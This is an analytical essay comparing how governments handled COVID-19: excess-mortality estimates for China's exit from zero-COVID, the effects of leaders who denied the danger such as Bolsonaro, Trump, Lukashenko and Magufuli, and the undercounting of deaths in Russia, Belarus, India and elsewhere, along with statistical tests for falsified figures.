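|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Searches for mourning and funerals | 0.71 | 51 |
| Jha and colleagues | Family survey | 1.35 | 96 |
| Du and colleagues | Infection survey and model | 1.41 (1.14 to 1.73) | 100 |
| Xiao and colleagues | University obituaries and searches | 1.87 (0.71 to 4.43) | 133 |
| He, Li and Quan | Death notices of elites | 1.44 to 2.56 | 102 to 182 |

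None of these estimates is precise. University employees are older than the general population, which could make Xiao and colleagues' estimate too high, but they also have better health care, which could make it too low. Only about 4 percent of the people Jha and colleagues invited completed the survey. Fung and colleagues reviewed the research and rated all the national studies of excess mortality as having a high risk of bias.

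They gave their highest rating to two small studies that used death registers. In one district of Shanghai, 20,990 people died between 7 December and 23 February, 174 percent more than expected. In a town of 66,703 people, deaths over two months were 154 percent higher than expected. Xiao and colleagues, who did not have access to the registers, had estimated a 176 percent increase for Shanghai as a whole. The periods and age groups differ somewhat, and agreement in Shanghai cannot confirm the estimates for poorer provinces, but it makes a large overestimate less likely.

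The government's own totals also point to a large wave. The National Bureau of Statistics reported 10.4 million deaths from all causes in 2022 and 11.1 million in 2023, compared with an annual average of 10.0 million from 2018 to 2020. The two years together had 1.5 million more deaths than two years at that average, though an aging population accounts for some of the increase.

Other estimates are much lower. A model that applied death rates from South Korea and Hong Kong to China produced 153,000 to 249,000 COVID-19 deaths in its main scenario. The range rose to roughly 620,000 to 990,000 under the assumption that everyone caught the virus, which is closer to the survey result of 90 percent. Li used samples from official yearbooks and found fewer deaths than expected in every year from 2020 to 2023. The shortfall reached 30 percent in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the bureau's national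 totals. With 2021 as the baseline, the same data show nearly two million excess deaths in the year of the exit wave.

The death toll seems most likely to have been between one and two million. The estimate by Xiao and colleagues is about 23 times the official count of 81,000 deaths up to the end of January. Deliberate concealment may not explain the whole gap, because the official count covered only deaths in hospitals.

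### China and the United States

Defenders of zero-COVID can accept the high estimates and still argue that the policy saved lives. The calculation is:

- 1.87 million ÷ 1.41 billion = about 133 deaths per 100,000 people

Du and colleagues put reported US deaths up to June 2023 at 3,332 per million people, or 333 per 100,000. China's rate would then be about 40 percent of the US rate. China would have had 4.7 million deaths at the US rate.

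The two numbers measure different things, because one is excess mortality over two months and the other is official COVID-19 deaths over more than three years. A fairer comparison favors China a little more. The United States normally has about 2.9 million deaths a year, so its 11 percent excess from 2020 to 2023 is roughly 380 deaths per 100,000 people. China's total for the same four years would include few deaths before the exit wave but an unknown number from later waves. Even the top of Xiao and colleagues' range, 4.43 million deaths, is 314 per 100,000.

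Huang and colleagues estimate that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than expected between January 2020 and November 2022 and about 713,000 excess deaths afterward, a net 767,000 fewer deaths. They acknowledge that the search data behind these estimates can be imprecise, and their result also depends on an unusually low estimate of deaths in the exit wave. But the basic argument is sound, because holding off the virus let China avoid the deadlier variants and gave it time to vaccinate.

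The United States is a low bar for comparison, however. New Zealand also pursued elimination, and its excess mortality for 2020 to 2023 was between 20 and 55 per 100,000 on the main estimates. It was richer than China and easier to isolate, but it had also vaccinated most adults before the virus spread widely. The comparison with Japan depends on the measure. Japan reported only 60 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000, but its excess mortality was 226 per 100,000, well above most estimates for China. Japan's population is also much older than China's.

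### The deaths China could have avoided

The main objection to the defenders' calculation is that it compares China with a country that did badly, when China could have done much better. In May 2022, seven months before the exit, Cai and colleagues projected that with that March's vaccination coverage and no strict controls, 1.55 million people would die within six months. Patients would have needed a million intensive care beds at the peak, and China had 64,000. Unvaccinated people over 60 accounted for three quarters of the projected deaths.

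About 52 million people over 60 were not fully vaccinated. Fully vaccinating all of them would have cut projected deaths by 60.8 percent, or about 940,000. Giving half of all patients with symptoms an antiviral drug that was 80 percent effective would have cut deaths by 40 percent, and giving all of them one that was 89 percent effective would have cut deaths by 89 percent. No single measure would have reduced deaths to the 88,000 that influenza causes in a typical year, but a combination of vaccines, drugs and moderate restrictions could have.

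A later model from the University of Hong Kong, cited in the Los Angeles Times report, suggested that better vaccination and stocks of antivirals could have prevented 200,000 to 300,000 deaths. The larger estimate by Cai and colleagues is probably an upper limit, because no campaign reaches every older person and about 40 percent of people over 80 already had a booster by December, twice the share in March. Still, the government's controls allowed it to choose when to end the policy, and it did so at the start of winter. Even 200,000 deaths is more than twice the number it had reported by the end of January.

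### Carrying out a policy and revising one

China's government has held no public inquiry like those in Britain and New Zealand, and in February 2023 its leaders declared a "decisive victory" over the disease. The State Council Information Office's *Covid-19 Prevention, Control and Origins Tracing* (2025), a white paper published in April, presents the official view of the pandemic. One of its three chapters is titled "The Mismanaged Response of the US to the Covid-19 Pandemic", as the National Health Commission's *China releases white paper on Covid-19 prevention, control and origins tracing* (2025) notes. The white paper came out 12 days after the White House launched a website blaming a Chinese laboratory leak, and it repeated the claim that the virus may have originated in the United States, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Covid-19 originated in US in response to Trump’s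 claim* (2025). Answering questions about the paper, the National Health Commission (2025) said that China had been "open and transparent in sharing information", which is hard to reconcile with the missing death registrations.

Zero-COVID supports Stasavage's view that a capable autocracy can act with great force. Few governments could have tested whole cities within days, and for two years the effort saved many lives. But the same state apparatus worked poorly for persuading older people to get vaccinated, and officials had far more to fear from an outbreak than from low vaccination rates.

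The government failed to change course even though experts had given the cabinet a plan in March 2022 and the danger to unvaccinated older people was visible in Hong Kong. Xi had no reason to act on the advice before the congress, because no election, court or opposition party could penalize him for delaying. Sen's argument about famine depends on this kind of political pressure. Street protests briefly put such pressure on Xi in late November, but by then there was no time left to prepare.

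New Zealand's ministers also planned their exit from zero-COVID too late, but they lost weeks, while China lost about nine months. Singapore makes it harder to generalize about autocracies, because its government could not easily lose an election either, yet it had planned its exit by mid-2021.

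## Leaders who denied the danger: Brazil, the United States, Belarus and Tanzania

China's leaders treated the virus as a grave threat from late January 2020, while several presidents elsewhere told their citizens there was little to fear. Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Donald Trump of the United States governed democracies; Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus and John Magufuli of Tanzania ruled autocratically. All four had first won office in contested elections, Lukashenko in 1994, so they differed less in how they came to power than in who could overrule or remove them.

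### Bolsonaro, the governors and the Supreme Court

Bolsonaro called COVID-19 a "little flu" and a "media trick". On 15 March 2020 he joined a street demonstration, where he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On 24 March, in a broadcast that every television and radio station had to carry, he attacked the states' restrictions and said his "history of athleticism" would protect him. He dismissed his health minister in April. The next one resigned within a month, and an army general with no medical training took over.

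Brazil's governors ignored President Jair Bolsonaro, and every state adopted social distancing measures. In April 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that states and cities could set their own restrictions. When the health ministry stopped publishing cumulative deaths that June, the court ordered it to resume. Congress approved emergency payments of R$600 a month for poor and informal workers, three times what the government had first proposed. Grogan and Donald count Brazil among the countries where local governments and community groups stepped in because the national government had failed.

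Holding the president to account took much longer. The Senate opened an inquiry in April 2021, on the Supreme Court's orders, and six months later recommended charging Bolsonaro with nine offenses, including crimes against humanity. The prosecutor general, whom Bolsonaro had appointed, did not charge him. Voters narrowly removed him in October 2022. *COVID-19 denialism in Brazil* (2022) gives an official death toll of 683,411 by September 2022, or about one Brazilian in 300.

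*More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) examines how much Bolsonaro's words mattered by studying what people did after the demonstration and the broadcast. It uses location data from 60 million phones to measure the share that stayed within 450 meters of home each day in 3,975 municipalities. It classifies a municipality as pro-government if Bolsonaro's share of the 2018 vote there was above the median for its state. Comparing places within the same state matters because governors set most of the rules. The study also adjusts for poverty, rural location and the dates of state restrictions.

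Distancing followed parallel trends in the two groups of municipalities before the first event. Afterward, distancing in pro-government places fell by about 1.1 percentage points relative to the others, and the effect of an event lasted at least a week. In-person card spending rose at the same time. Other presidential broadcasts, in which Bolsonaro did not attack distancing, had no such effect. The effect was concentrated in places with local television stations, active Twitter users or many Evangelical Christians, a group that strongly supported him.

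The drop was small compared with the general change in behavior. Across the country, the share of phones staying near home rose from 25 percent in February to 53 percent in early April, despite the president's statements. But the study measures only the difference between two kinds of places, so it misses any effect Bolsonaro had on both. It also doesn't show whether his supporters went out more or his opponents stayed home more. Ajzenman and colleagues found that reported cases rose about six days after the events, but this result is fragile because 95 percent of their daily observations had no cases. Their simulation suggests that one such event would have led to 9.2 percent more new infections nationwide after ten days.

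Studies of deaths reached similar conclusions. *Populism and health* (Fernandes and Fernandes, 2022) found less distancing and more cases and deaths in 2020 in municipalities where Bolsonaro had done well. The vote for the traditional right did not predict these outcomes, and the vote for Bolsonaro did not predict severe respiratory illness before the pandemic. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths where Bolsonaro received more votes in either election. Wealth complicates these comparisons because Bolsonaro did best in richer municipalities. *COVID-19 denialism in Brazil* found that richer places fared worse despite having more private health care. The phone study is stronger evidence because it follows the same places over time, but it covers only the first weeks.

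### Trump and a divided country

Trump knew more than he told the public. In a recorded interview on 7 February 2020, he told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus was deadlier than even severe flu. Three weeks later he said publicly that it would disappear one day "like a miracle". In March he told Woodward that he liked playing the danger down because he did not want to create a panic.

Donald Trump's policies were less consistent than Bolsonaro's. From 2 February, he barred most foreign travelers who had recently been in China. He declared a national emergency on 13 March and three days later asked Americans to avoid gatherings. In April he called on Twitter to "liberate" three states whose Democratic governors had imposed restrictions. He also promoted unproven treatments and mocked people for wearing masks.

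Trump claimed "total" authority over when the country would reopen, but American states hold most public health powers, and within days he left the decision to the governors. By then, more than 40 states had ordered people to stay home. This division of power also obstructed officials who wanted to act. States bid against one another for medical equipment. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020, and in November the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on religious services.

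Voters removed Trump in November 2020. By the official count, about 400,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 when he left office, and roughly 1.1 million had died by May 2023. Most of the deaths therefore came under his successor, even though Trump's program, Operation Warp Speed, had helped produce vaccines.

Researchers have tried to find out whether members of Trump's Republican Party were more likely to die than Democrats. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* compared counties and found that, in the first three months, the virus mainly hit Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections. Between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times those of Democratic-leaning counties, even after adjustment for several social disadvantages. But county death rates do not show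 whether the people who died were Republicans.

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, avoided this problem by matching 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio to individual voter records from 2017. They calculated excess deaths against a baseline from 2018 and 2019 for each party, age group and county:

| Period | Excess deaths, Republicans | Excess deaths, Democrats | Gap adjusted for age and state |
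|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points (6.0 to 9.3) |

The gap appeared only after every adult could get a vaccine, and it was largest in counties with low vaccination rates. This strongly suggests that refusing vaccination caused much of it, though Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated and could not adjust for illness, income or health insurance. Most of the gap came from Ohio, while the difference in Florida was small and mostly not statistically significant. One possible reason is that the Ohio sample may contain more committed partisans, because the researchers identified them by whether they had voted in a party's primary, whereas Florida voters register with a party.

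The county results and the individual results for the first year are compatible, because Republicans and Democrats in the same town shared hospitals, local rules and outbreaks. A county's politics could therefore affect the risk to everyone who lived there.

More recent evidence suggests that part of the divide has little to do with COVID-19. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed Americans who were in their early forties by 2022. Very conservative people were 1.14 percentage points more likely than very liberal ones to die of disease between 2020 and 2022, and causes other than COVID-19 accounted for most of that difference. Conservatives' health had already fallen behind by 2016–2018. The estimates are imprecise because few people die at that age. A slow trend also does not easily explain why the gap in Florida and Ohio opened so suddenly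 in 2021.

Trump's part in that gap is hard to isolate because he had left office by then and was recommending the vaccines. Some of his supporters booed him for it at a rally in Alabama in August 2021. He had encouraged distrust of experts for a year and could not reverse it.

### Lukashenko and Magufuli

Lukashenko called the fear of COVID-19 a "psychosis" and recommended vodka, saunas and work on a tractor. Belarus traced contacts and isolated patients, but it never had a national lockdown. Its football league kept playing, and on 9 May 2020 thousands of soldiers marched in a military parade in Minsk.

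Nobody in the Belarusian state could overrule Lukashenko, because parliament had no opposition members and the courts were not independent. Volunteers raised money for hospitals' protective equipment, and many people kept their distance without being ordered to. In August 2020 officials announced that Lukashenko had won an election with 80 percent of the vote, and the police crushed the huge protests that followed. When the health ministry made masks compulsory in October 2021, Lukashenko criticized the rule, and the government dropped it within two weeks. The official death counts were false, so they cannot be used to estimate how many deaths his policy caused.

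Magufuli, who had a doctorate in chemistry, at first closed schools and banned most gatherings. But he kept churches and mosques open, saying the virus could not survive in the body of Christ. In May 2020 he announced that samples from a goat and a papaya had tested positive, which he took as proof that the tests were faulty. The government suspended the head of the national laboratory and stopped publishing figures, leaving the total at 509 cases and 21 deaths. In June Magufuli declared that prayer had rid Tanzania of the virus. New rules in July barred websites from publishing information about outbreaks without official approval.

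Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, won another term in October 2020 in an election the opposition called fraudulent. Early in 2021 he questioned the safety of vaccines, and his health minister said Tanzania had no plans to obtain any. Catholic bishops warned of a new wave of infections, but no court or legislature challenged the president.

Magufuli died in March 2021. The government said he had a heart condition, while opposition politicians said he had caught COVID-19. His vice president, Samia Suluhu Hassan, succeeded him and appointed a committee of experts in April. Her government published new figures in June, joined the international vaccine-sharing program COVAX, and began vaccinating in July. Hassan publicly received one of the first doses.

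The ruling party and the constitution had not changed, so this reversal is good evidence that Magufuli himself was responsible for much of the policy. Burundi had also begun to take the virus more seriously after its president, Pierre Nkurunziza, died in June 2020. Magufuli had shown no sign of changing his mind, though vaccines and the Delta variant might eventually have persuaded him. Tanzania registers too few deaths for anyone to say how many people died because of the delay.

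### Did populists do worse?

Researchers usually class Bolsonaro and Trump as populists, and several have asked whether more people died under populist governments. *Populism and COVID-19* (Bayerlein, Boese and colleagues, 2021) compared 42 mostly rich countries during 2020. Eleven had populists in government. Excess mortality averaged 17.6 percent in those countries and 8.2 percent in the others. The difference was about 8 percentage points after adjustment for world region and week of the year, and about 7 points after adjustment instead for age, income, health care and other factors.

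The evidence on how populists caused these deaths is much weaker. On the ordinary index of containment and health measures, populist governments scored higher than others. Bayerlein and colleagues suspected that some measures served to consolidate power, so they subtracted a score for violations of democratic standards. A government with 70 points for its measures and 30 for violations would then score 40, the same as one with 40 points for its measures and no violations. Populists appeared to have done less only after this subtraction. Similarly, people's movement hardly differed between populist-led and other countries until the researchers multiplied it by the share of tests that were positive, which is high wherever an outbreak is bad.

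The difference in deaths does not depend on these adjustments, but the researchers say their study shows correlation, not cause. The sample also had no mortality data for India or for any part of Turkey outside Istanbul.

*How populists fuel polarization and fail their response to COVID-19* proposes polarization as another explanation. It finds that populism was associated with more hostility between political camps, which was associated with higher excess mortality. People may ignore health advice from politicians they regard as enemies. But polarization also helps populists win power, so it may be both a cause and a result of their success. The article also summarizes conflicting studies. One, of 100 countries, found that populists imposed fewer health measures in February and March 2020. Another found that European countries with far-right governments did no worse than others, and a third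 found no link between populist government and COVID-19 deaths.

One reason for the conflict is that most populists did not deny the danger. The Tony Blair Institute's *Pandemic Populism* classified 12 of 17 populist leaders as taking the virus seriously by August 2020. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave about 1.4 billion people four hours' notice of a national lockdown on 24 March 2020, when the country had only about 500 confirmed cases. Poland and Hungary also acted early. But an early lockdown did not guarantee lasting success. Modi held large election rallies in spring 2021 as a catastrophic wave was building.

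*Populist governance and populism's host ideology in the fight against COVID-19* (2026) compares the right-wing Bolsonaro with Mexico's left-wing Andrés Manuel López Obrador and concludes that both populism and the ideology attached to it shaped decisions.

Governments without populist leaders could also fail badly. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* reports that Belgium had 158 excess deaths per 100,000 people by December 2020, compared with 97 in Brazil. By December 2022, Peru had 946, the highest rate among the countries in the paper, even though it had locked down early and researchers do not usually class its presidents during the deadliest months as populists.

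Countries with populist governments probably lost more lives on average in 2020, but the link is uncertain, and the populist label is a poor guide to how any one country fared. Whether a leader denied the danger seems a better guide, and the Brazilian phone data show that such denial changed people's behavior.

### Are democracies more likely to choose such leaders?

In *Why Democracies Do Better at Surviving Pandemics*, Vinjamuri (May 2020) observed that democracies were among both the best and the worst performers, and that they did best without populist leaders. Doing worse under populists is a serious weakness if democracies often elect them. Bolsonaro and Trump show that voters can choose leaders who will dismiss expert advice in an emergency.

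None of these studies shows that democracies elect leaders who deny the danger more often than autocracies end up with them. Bayerlein and colleagues' theoretical model describes how voters come to support populists, but their statistics only compare countries that already had populist governments with those that did not. Their sample also contains too few autocracies to settle the question. A proper test would compare how often leaders of each regime type denied the danger, and would have to include Belarus, Tanzania and Turkmenistan, whose government banned the diagnosis.

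### Did institutions limit the damage?

There is better evidence that democratic institutions restrained leaders who denied the danger. Governors in Brazil and the United States kept restrictions their presidents opposed, while in Belarus even the health ministry could not keep its mask rule.

It is harder to show that this saved lives. *How populists fuel polarization and fail their response to COVID-19* summarizes a study that found more COVID-19 deaths per person under populist governments, but a weaker effect in democracies. The study used official death counts, so if populist autocrats concealed more deaths than populists in democracies did, the true difference between the two would be larger than it found. The large rise in distancing in Brazil also suggests that governors' orders and people's own caution outweighed Bolsonaro's message, though nobody can say how much of the rise was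 due to the governors.

Institutions could stop a president from blocking local restrictions, but they could not make him run a competent national response. Elections were also a slow remedy, since Brazilians could not vote on Bolsonaro until more than two and a half years after the country's first case, when most of the deaths had occurred.

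## Official death counts in Russia, Belarus and India

Other countries besides Belarus and Tanzania also reported far too few COVID-19 deaths, and the size of the undercount affects any comparison of regime types. By 30 June 2020, the median authoritarian country had reported 8.6 deaths per million people and the median full democracy 130.8 (Kapoor, Malani and colleagues, 2020, *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data*). If autocracies hid more of their deaths, underreporting explains part of that gap.

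An official death count can be wrong for several reasons. A government may define a COVID-19 death narrowly, as China did during its exit wave. It may test so few people that doctors record COVID-19 deaths as pneumonia. Its registration system may miss deaths, especially in villages, or officials may falsify the figures. An accurate count therefore requires both a state that can record deaths and leaders willing to publish them, as Knutsen and Kolvani (2022) argue in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*.

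Excess mortality does not depend on COVID-19 tests or on how a country defines a COVID-19 death, and it exposes false COVID-19 figures unless the government also falsifies or withholds its other death records. It does not correct for weak registration, because unregistered deaths are missing from both the COVID-19 count and the total for all causes.

Karlinsky and Kobak (2021), in *Tracking excess mortality across countries during the COVID-19 pandemic*, collected death records from 103 countries and territories. They projected the seasonal pattern and trend of 2015–2019 forward to get the expected deaths. Some statistics offices could not help them. Vietnam's had monthly figures only for traffic deaths, and Liberia's had no system for collecting routine death data nationwide. These are some of their results:

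| Country | Data up to | Official COVID-19 deaths | Excess deaths | Undercount ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | June 2021 | 90,000 | 39,000 | 0.4 |
| United States | June 2021 | 590,000 | 640,000 | 1.1 |
| Mexico | May 2021 | 220,000 | 470,000 | 2.1 |
| South Africa | June 2021 | 60,000 | 160,000 | 2.7 |
| Russia | April 2021 | 110,000 | 500,000 | 4.5 |
| Belarus | June 2020 | 390 | 5,700 | 14.5 |
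| Nicaragua | August 2020 | 140 | 7,000 | 50.8 |
| Tajikistan | December 2020 | 90 | 9,000 | 100 |

Germany's ratio is below 1 probably because the country counted COVID-19 deaths well while restrictions prevented deaths from influenza. The ratios for Mexico and South Africa show that democracies could miss more than half of their COVID-19 deaths.

### Russia

Russia's government published several death counts, and the lowest went to the international dashboards. The government's virus response center, which issued daily figures, had reported 57,015 deaths by the end of 2020. Rosstat, the federal statistics agency, works from death certificates. *Excess mortality in Russia and its regions compared to high income countries* (Timonin, Klimkin and colleagues, 2021) reports Rosstat's preliminary total for the year as 163,325 deaths with COVID-19 as the underlying or a contributing cause. Rosstat's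 final figure, which counted only deaths with COVID-19 as the underlying cause, was 144,691, about 2.5 times the response center's total.

Definitions account for part of the difference. Kobak (2021), in *Excess mortality reveals Covid's true toll in Russia*, added up Russia's monthly reports for April to November 2020, which sorted the deaths into four groups:

- confirmed COVID-19: 58,900
- suspected COVID-19: 12,000
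- deaths that COVID-19 had influenced: 11,300
- deaths of infected people from causes that officials called unrelated: 33,800

Kobak argued that all 116,000 deaths belonged in the count under WHO's definition. That figure may be too high, since some people in the last group probably died of something else. But even without that group, the total is 82,200, about twice the 40,500 deaths shown on the dashboards.

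Excess mortality over the same months was about 264,100, or 6.5 times the dashboard figure. Kobak checked whether the lockdown could have caused these deaths. Most regions locked down at the end of March, long before the virus reached many of them, and deaths in those regions stayed near normal until the virus arrived. In Bashkortostan, they rose suddenly in July. In Moscow and St. Petersburg, excess mortality was close to the COVID-19 deaths in the monthly reports. Elsewhere it was usually far higher. In Chechnya it reached 30 times the deaths in the daily reports, in Tatarstan 70 times and in Bashkortostan 110 times. A shortage of tests might explain a single-digit ratio, but it is unlikely to explain one as high as 110.

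Timonin and colleagues found the same problem by comparing reported COVID-19 deaths with excess deaths. Countries with more reported deaths also tended to have more excess deaths (a correlation of 0.75), but across Russia's regions the correlation was slightly negative (−0.09). It rose to 0.38 when they used death certificates instead of daily reports, so some of the error arose between the certificate and the daily report. The correlation was still modest, which suggests that the certificates missed many deaths too.

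Russian officials used the low count to praise their own response. In June 2020 the president's press secretary suggested to CNN that Russia's health care might be more effective than other countries'. That December, Deputy Prime Minister Tatiana Golikova said COVID-19 accounted for at least 80 percent of the year's excess deaths. Six weeks later she put the share at 31 percent, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Yearly Mortality Surges 20% in 2020* (2021).

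*Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (Badman, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports 104,937 official COVID-19 deaths in Russia by April 2021 and about 443,700 excess deaths, 4.2 times as many. The latest estimate, from a March 2026 working paper, is more than one million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is almost twice the number officially attributed to the disease, according to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *Beyond COVID-19 deaths*. The ratio is lower than 4.2, probably because the official number comes from death certificates instead of the daily reports. Diseases of the heart and blood vessels account for about 60 percent of the excess deaths that officials did not attribute to COVID-19. Doctors may have misclassified many of these deaths, and disrupted medical care may have caused others.

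Russia's government did not hide everything. Researchers could expose the daily count because Rosstat kept publishing monthly deaths from all causes for every region.

### Belarus and Turkey

Belarus released much less data. Before August 2021 its health ministry never reported more than 11 COVID-19 deaths in a day. Charter 97, an opposition news site, thought officials had capped the daily count at seven in the first wave and ten in the second. The government also stopped publishing deaths from all causes after June 2020. *Excess mortality in Belarus during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Kirpich, Shishkin and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there were between 2,953 and 3,690 more deaths than expected that June, compared with 157 reported COVID-19 deaths.

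For the following months, Kirpich and colleagues used Google searches. Searches for "coffin" were 148 percent above the expected level in September 2020, and searches for "funeral services" were 218 percent above it in January 2021. The results differ so much between phrases that they are better evidence of when people were dying than of how many died.

The missing records came from leaks and a hack. The news outlet Mediazona (2021) obtained data from registry offices in Minsk, which showed about 5,000 more deaths than usual in the city during 2020. The official COVID-19 toll for the whole country that year was 1,433. Later in 2021 the Cyber Partisans, a hacker group opposed to Lukashenko, said they had broken into the state's passport database. Journalists at Current Time, a Russian-language network funded by the US government, analyzed the records of 1.4 million people who had died since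 2010. According to Charter 97's *Excess Mortality In Belarus Over Year Of Epidemic*, they found more than 32,000 excess deaths between March 2020 and March 2021, about 14 times the official toll for those months.

The hackers wanted to bring down the government, so their data need checking. Lukashenko indirectly confirmed a loss of sensitive data when he told ministers who could not protect their computers to "write things by hand", according to DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime*. The government's own figures for the spring of 2020 are better support, because Karlinsky and Kobak found almost the same ratio in them. Later hacked records show more than 90,000 excess deaths from 2020 to 2022, compared with about 7,000 official deaths, according to Charter 97's *COVID-19 Claimed 90,000 Lives In Belarus, Not 7,000 As Authorities Say*.

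For four months in 2020, Turkey's health ministry left people without symptoms out of its daily case count. The country's statistics agency then withheld national death figures for 2020 and 2021 until early 2023. *Underdispersion* (Kobak, 2022) reports that a researcher using incomplete data estimated the undercount ratio at about 3.

Countries that withhold data are left out of most studies of excess mortality. If the governments with the most to hide are the most likely to withhold data, those studies will make autocracies look more honest than they were. But poor countries with weak death registration are also left out, whatever their form of government.

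### Peru's correction and India's dispute

Peru's government corrected its undercount on 31 May 2021, when it raised the official toll from 69,342 to 180,764 on the advice of an expert panel. It had been counting only people who had tested positive, and it now added probable cases. The undercount ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.0, and weekly official deaths now matched weekly excess deaths almost perfectly. This is good evidence that Peru's excess deaths were overwhelmingly due to the virus rather than to lockdowns or overcrowded hospitals.

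The correction came more than a year into the pandemic, so democracy did not guarantee an honest count from the start. The interim government that made it was about to leave office and had no candidate in the presidential runoff six days later. A president seeking another term might have found it harder to announce that the toll was more than twice as high as people had thought.

India is a harder case, partly because observers disagree about whether it was still a democracy. Its official toll was 533,665 in May 2025, according to Maktoob Media. WHO had estimated in 2022 that 4.7 million people in India died directly or indirectly because of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, nearly a third of its global total. The government objected that a mathematical model could not work for such a large country. The News Minute's *India saw over 20 lakh excess deaths in 2021* reports that the government also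 called models unnecessary, because India had "authentic data" from civil registration. Yet when Karlinsky and Kobak had asked for weekly, monthly or quarterly death figures, they were told that these were "not available."

India's government released the registration data for 2021 on 7 May 2025, when a military operation against Pakistan dominated the news. Registered deaths rose from 7.64 million in 2019 to 8.12 million in 2020 and 10.22 million in 2021, according to The Quint's *Will We Ever Know India’s Actual COVID Death Toll?*. The official COVID-19 toll for 2021 was only 332,468, according to Onmanorama's *CRS report rekindles debate on COVID-19 death undercounting in India* (2025).

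Some of the increase could come from better registration. If officials had registered only 85 percent of deaths in 2019, the true number would have been about 9.0 million, and complete registration would have added 1.35 million deaths to the records even if no more people had died. But recorded deaths had risen by 2.58 million by 2021, so even complete registration would explain only about half of the increase.

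*India's True COVID-19 Death Toll in 2021* (2025) estimates 2.3 million excess deaths that year, about seven times the reported COVID-19 deaths. An earlier study, *Estimates of pandemic excess mortality in India based on civil registration data*, used records from 12 states with about 60 percent of India's population. Deaths there between April 2020 and May 2021 were 28 percent higher than expected, which would mean 2.8 to 2.9 million excess deaths nationally if the rest of the country fared the same. The new data therefore confirm a very large undercount, but not WHO's estimate of 4.7 million. Unregistered deaths may account for some of the difference.

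Much of India's undercount may have been unintentional. Doctors certify the cause of fewer than a quarter of registered deaths, and tests were scarce during the wave of spring 2021. The 2025 reports attributed only 81,070 more deaths to COVID-19 than the official toll had, according to Jha (2025) of the *Hindustan Times*. However, weak administration does not easily explain why the gap was especially large in Gujarat, one of the richer states. By early 2022 Gujarat had reported only about 10,000 COVID-19 deaths but had approved more than 60,000 claims for compensation for such deaths. The rules for compensation were broader than those for the official count, but the state was still paying families for deaths it had left out of its toll.

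Unlike Belarus, India also had ways to expose the error. State registration offices released figures, journalists counted cremations, and the Supreme Court required the government to compensate victims' families. These checks did not make the national government revise its death toll.

### Testing for false figures

These cases cannot show whether autocracies in general undercounted deaths more. The simplest test, which Neumayer and Plümper also included in their regressions, is to compare the gap between excess and official deaths across regime types. Badman and colleagues did this for 83 countries, using democracy scores from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. Less democratic countries had higher undercount ratios. The correlation between democracy and the logarithm of the ratio was −0.62 even after they removed 15 countries with no excess deaths.

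But the ratio of excess to official deaths also rose with state fragility, a measure of how unstable and ineffective a state is. Autocracies are often fragile states, so a simple correlation cannot show whether a government hid deaths or was unable to count them. Badman and colleagues also used figures from different dates, dividing each country's latest available excess deaths by its official deaths up to April 2021. For Egypt, whose death records ended in November 2020, this gave a ratio of 6.8. Using matching dates gave 13.1.

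Kapoor and colleagues looked for a different sign of tampering, too little variation in the daily figures. Real counts fluctuate from day to day, while invented or adjusted ones may be too smooth. The researchers measured how far each day's figure was from a seven-day average. Each extra point on the EIU's 10-point democracy scale was associated with about a third more variation in daily deaths, measured by squared deviations.

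Autocracies' death counts may have looked smoother simply because they reported fewer deaths, rather than because officials manipulated the figures. A country with 500 deaths a day will normally see larger swings than a country with five, and Kapoor and colleagues adjusted for population, income and age, but not for the number of deaths. In democracies, offices that close at weekends and catch up on Mondays could add further variation.

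Kobak's test for "underdispersion" deals with this problem. If deaths are independent, the daily numbers follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. Daily deaths in a real epidemic usually vary more than that, because infections come in clusters and offices report late, so variation well below the Poisson level is suspicious.

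In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported daily death counts of 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793, with a mean of 794.7 and a variance of 10.6. Kobak simulated a million such weeks, and only seven had so little variation. In the same week, the United States had a mean of 1,657 and a variance of more than 130,000.

Kobak applied the test to 100 weeks of data from 237 countries and territories. It flagged 17 for their daily deaths, including Russia, Belarus and Turkey, and three more for their daily cases. Within Russia it flagged 82 of 85 regions, compared with none of 60 American health jurisdictions. A separate test of weekly figures flagged Nicaragua, which had reported exactly one death a week since the start of 2021. The eight countries with the highest known undercount ratios all failed at least one of the tests.

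India is not on the list, even though its official count missed most of its deaths. A country can pass the test with a very poor count, because the reported numbers still vary naturally if hospitals and registrars overlook deaths at random. It can also fail without hiding any deaths, if a clerk spreads a backlog evenly over the week.

Kapoor and colleagues also used Benford's law, which auditors use to look for fraud. In many sets of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 percent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. A growing epidemic can produce this pattern because a total that rises by a steady percentage takes much longer to get from 100 to 200 than from 900 to 1,000.

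The law works only when the numbers range widely, preferably from tens to many thousands, and most countries' figures do not. If daily deaths stay between 700 and 799 for a month, every figure begins with 7, however honest the count. Kapoor and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using cumulative totals from periods of rapid growth and pooling the countries in each regime class. Case totals fitted the law in every class. Death totals fitted it in full democracies but not in authoritarian countries, hybrid regimes or "flawed democracies", a class that then included the United States. Small outbreaks could have caused some of these failures, since a total that does not change for days repeats the same first digit. The law can also miss real fraud, because a government that divides all its totals by ten leaves the first digits unchanged.

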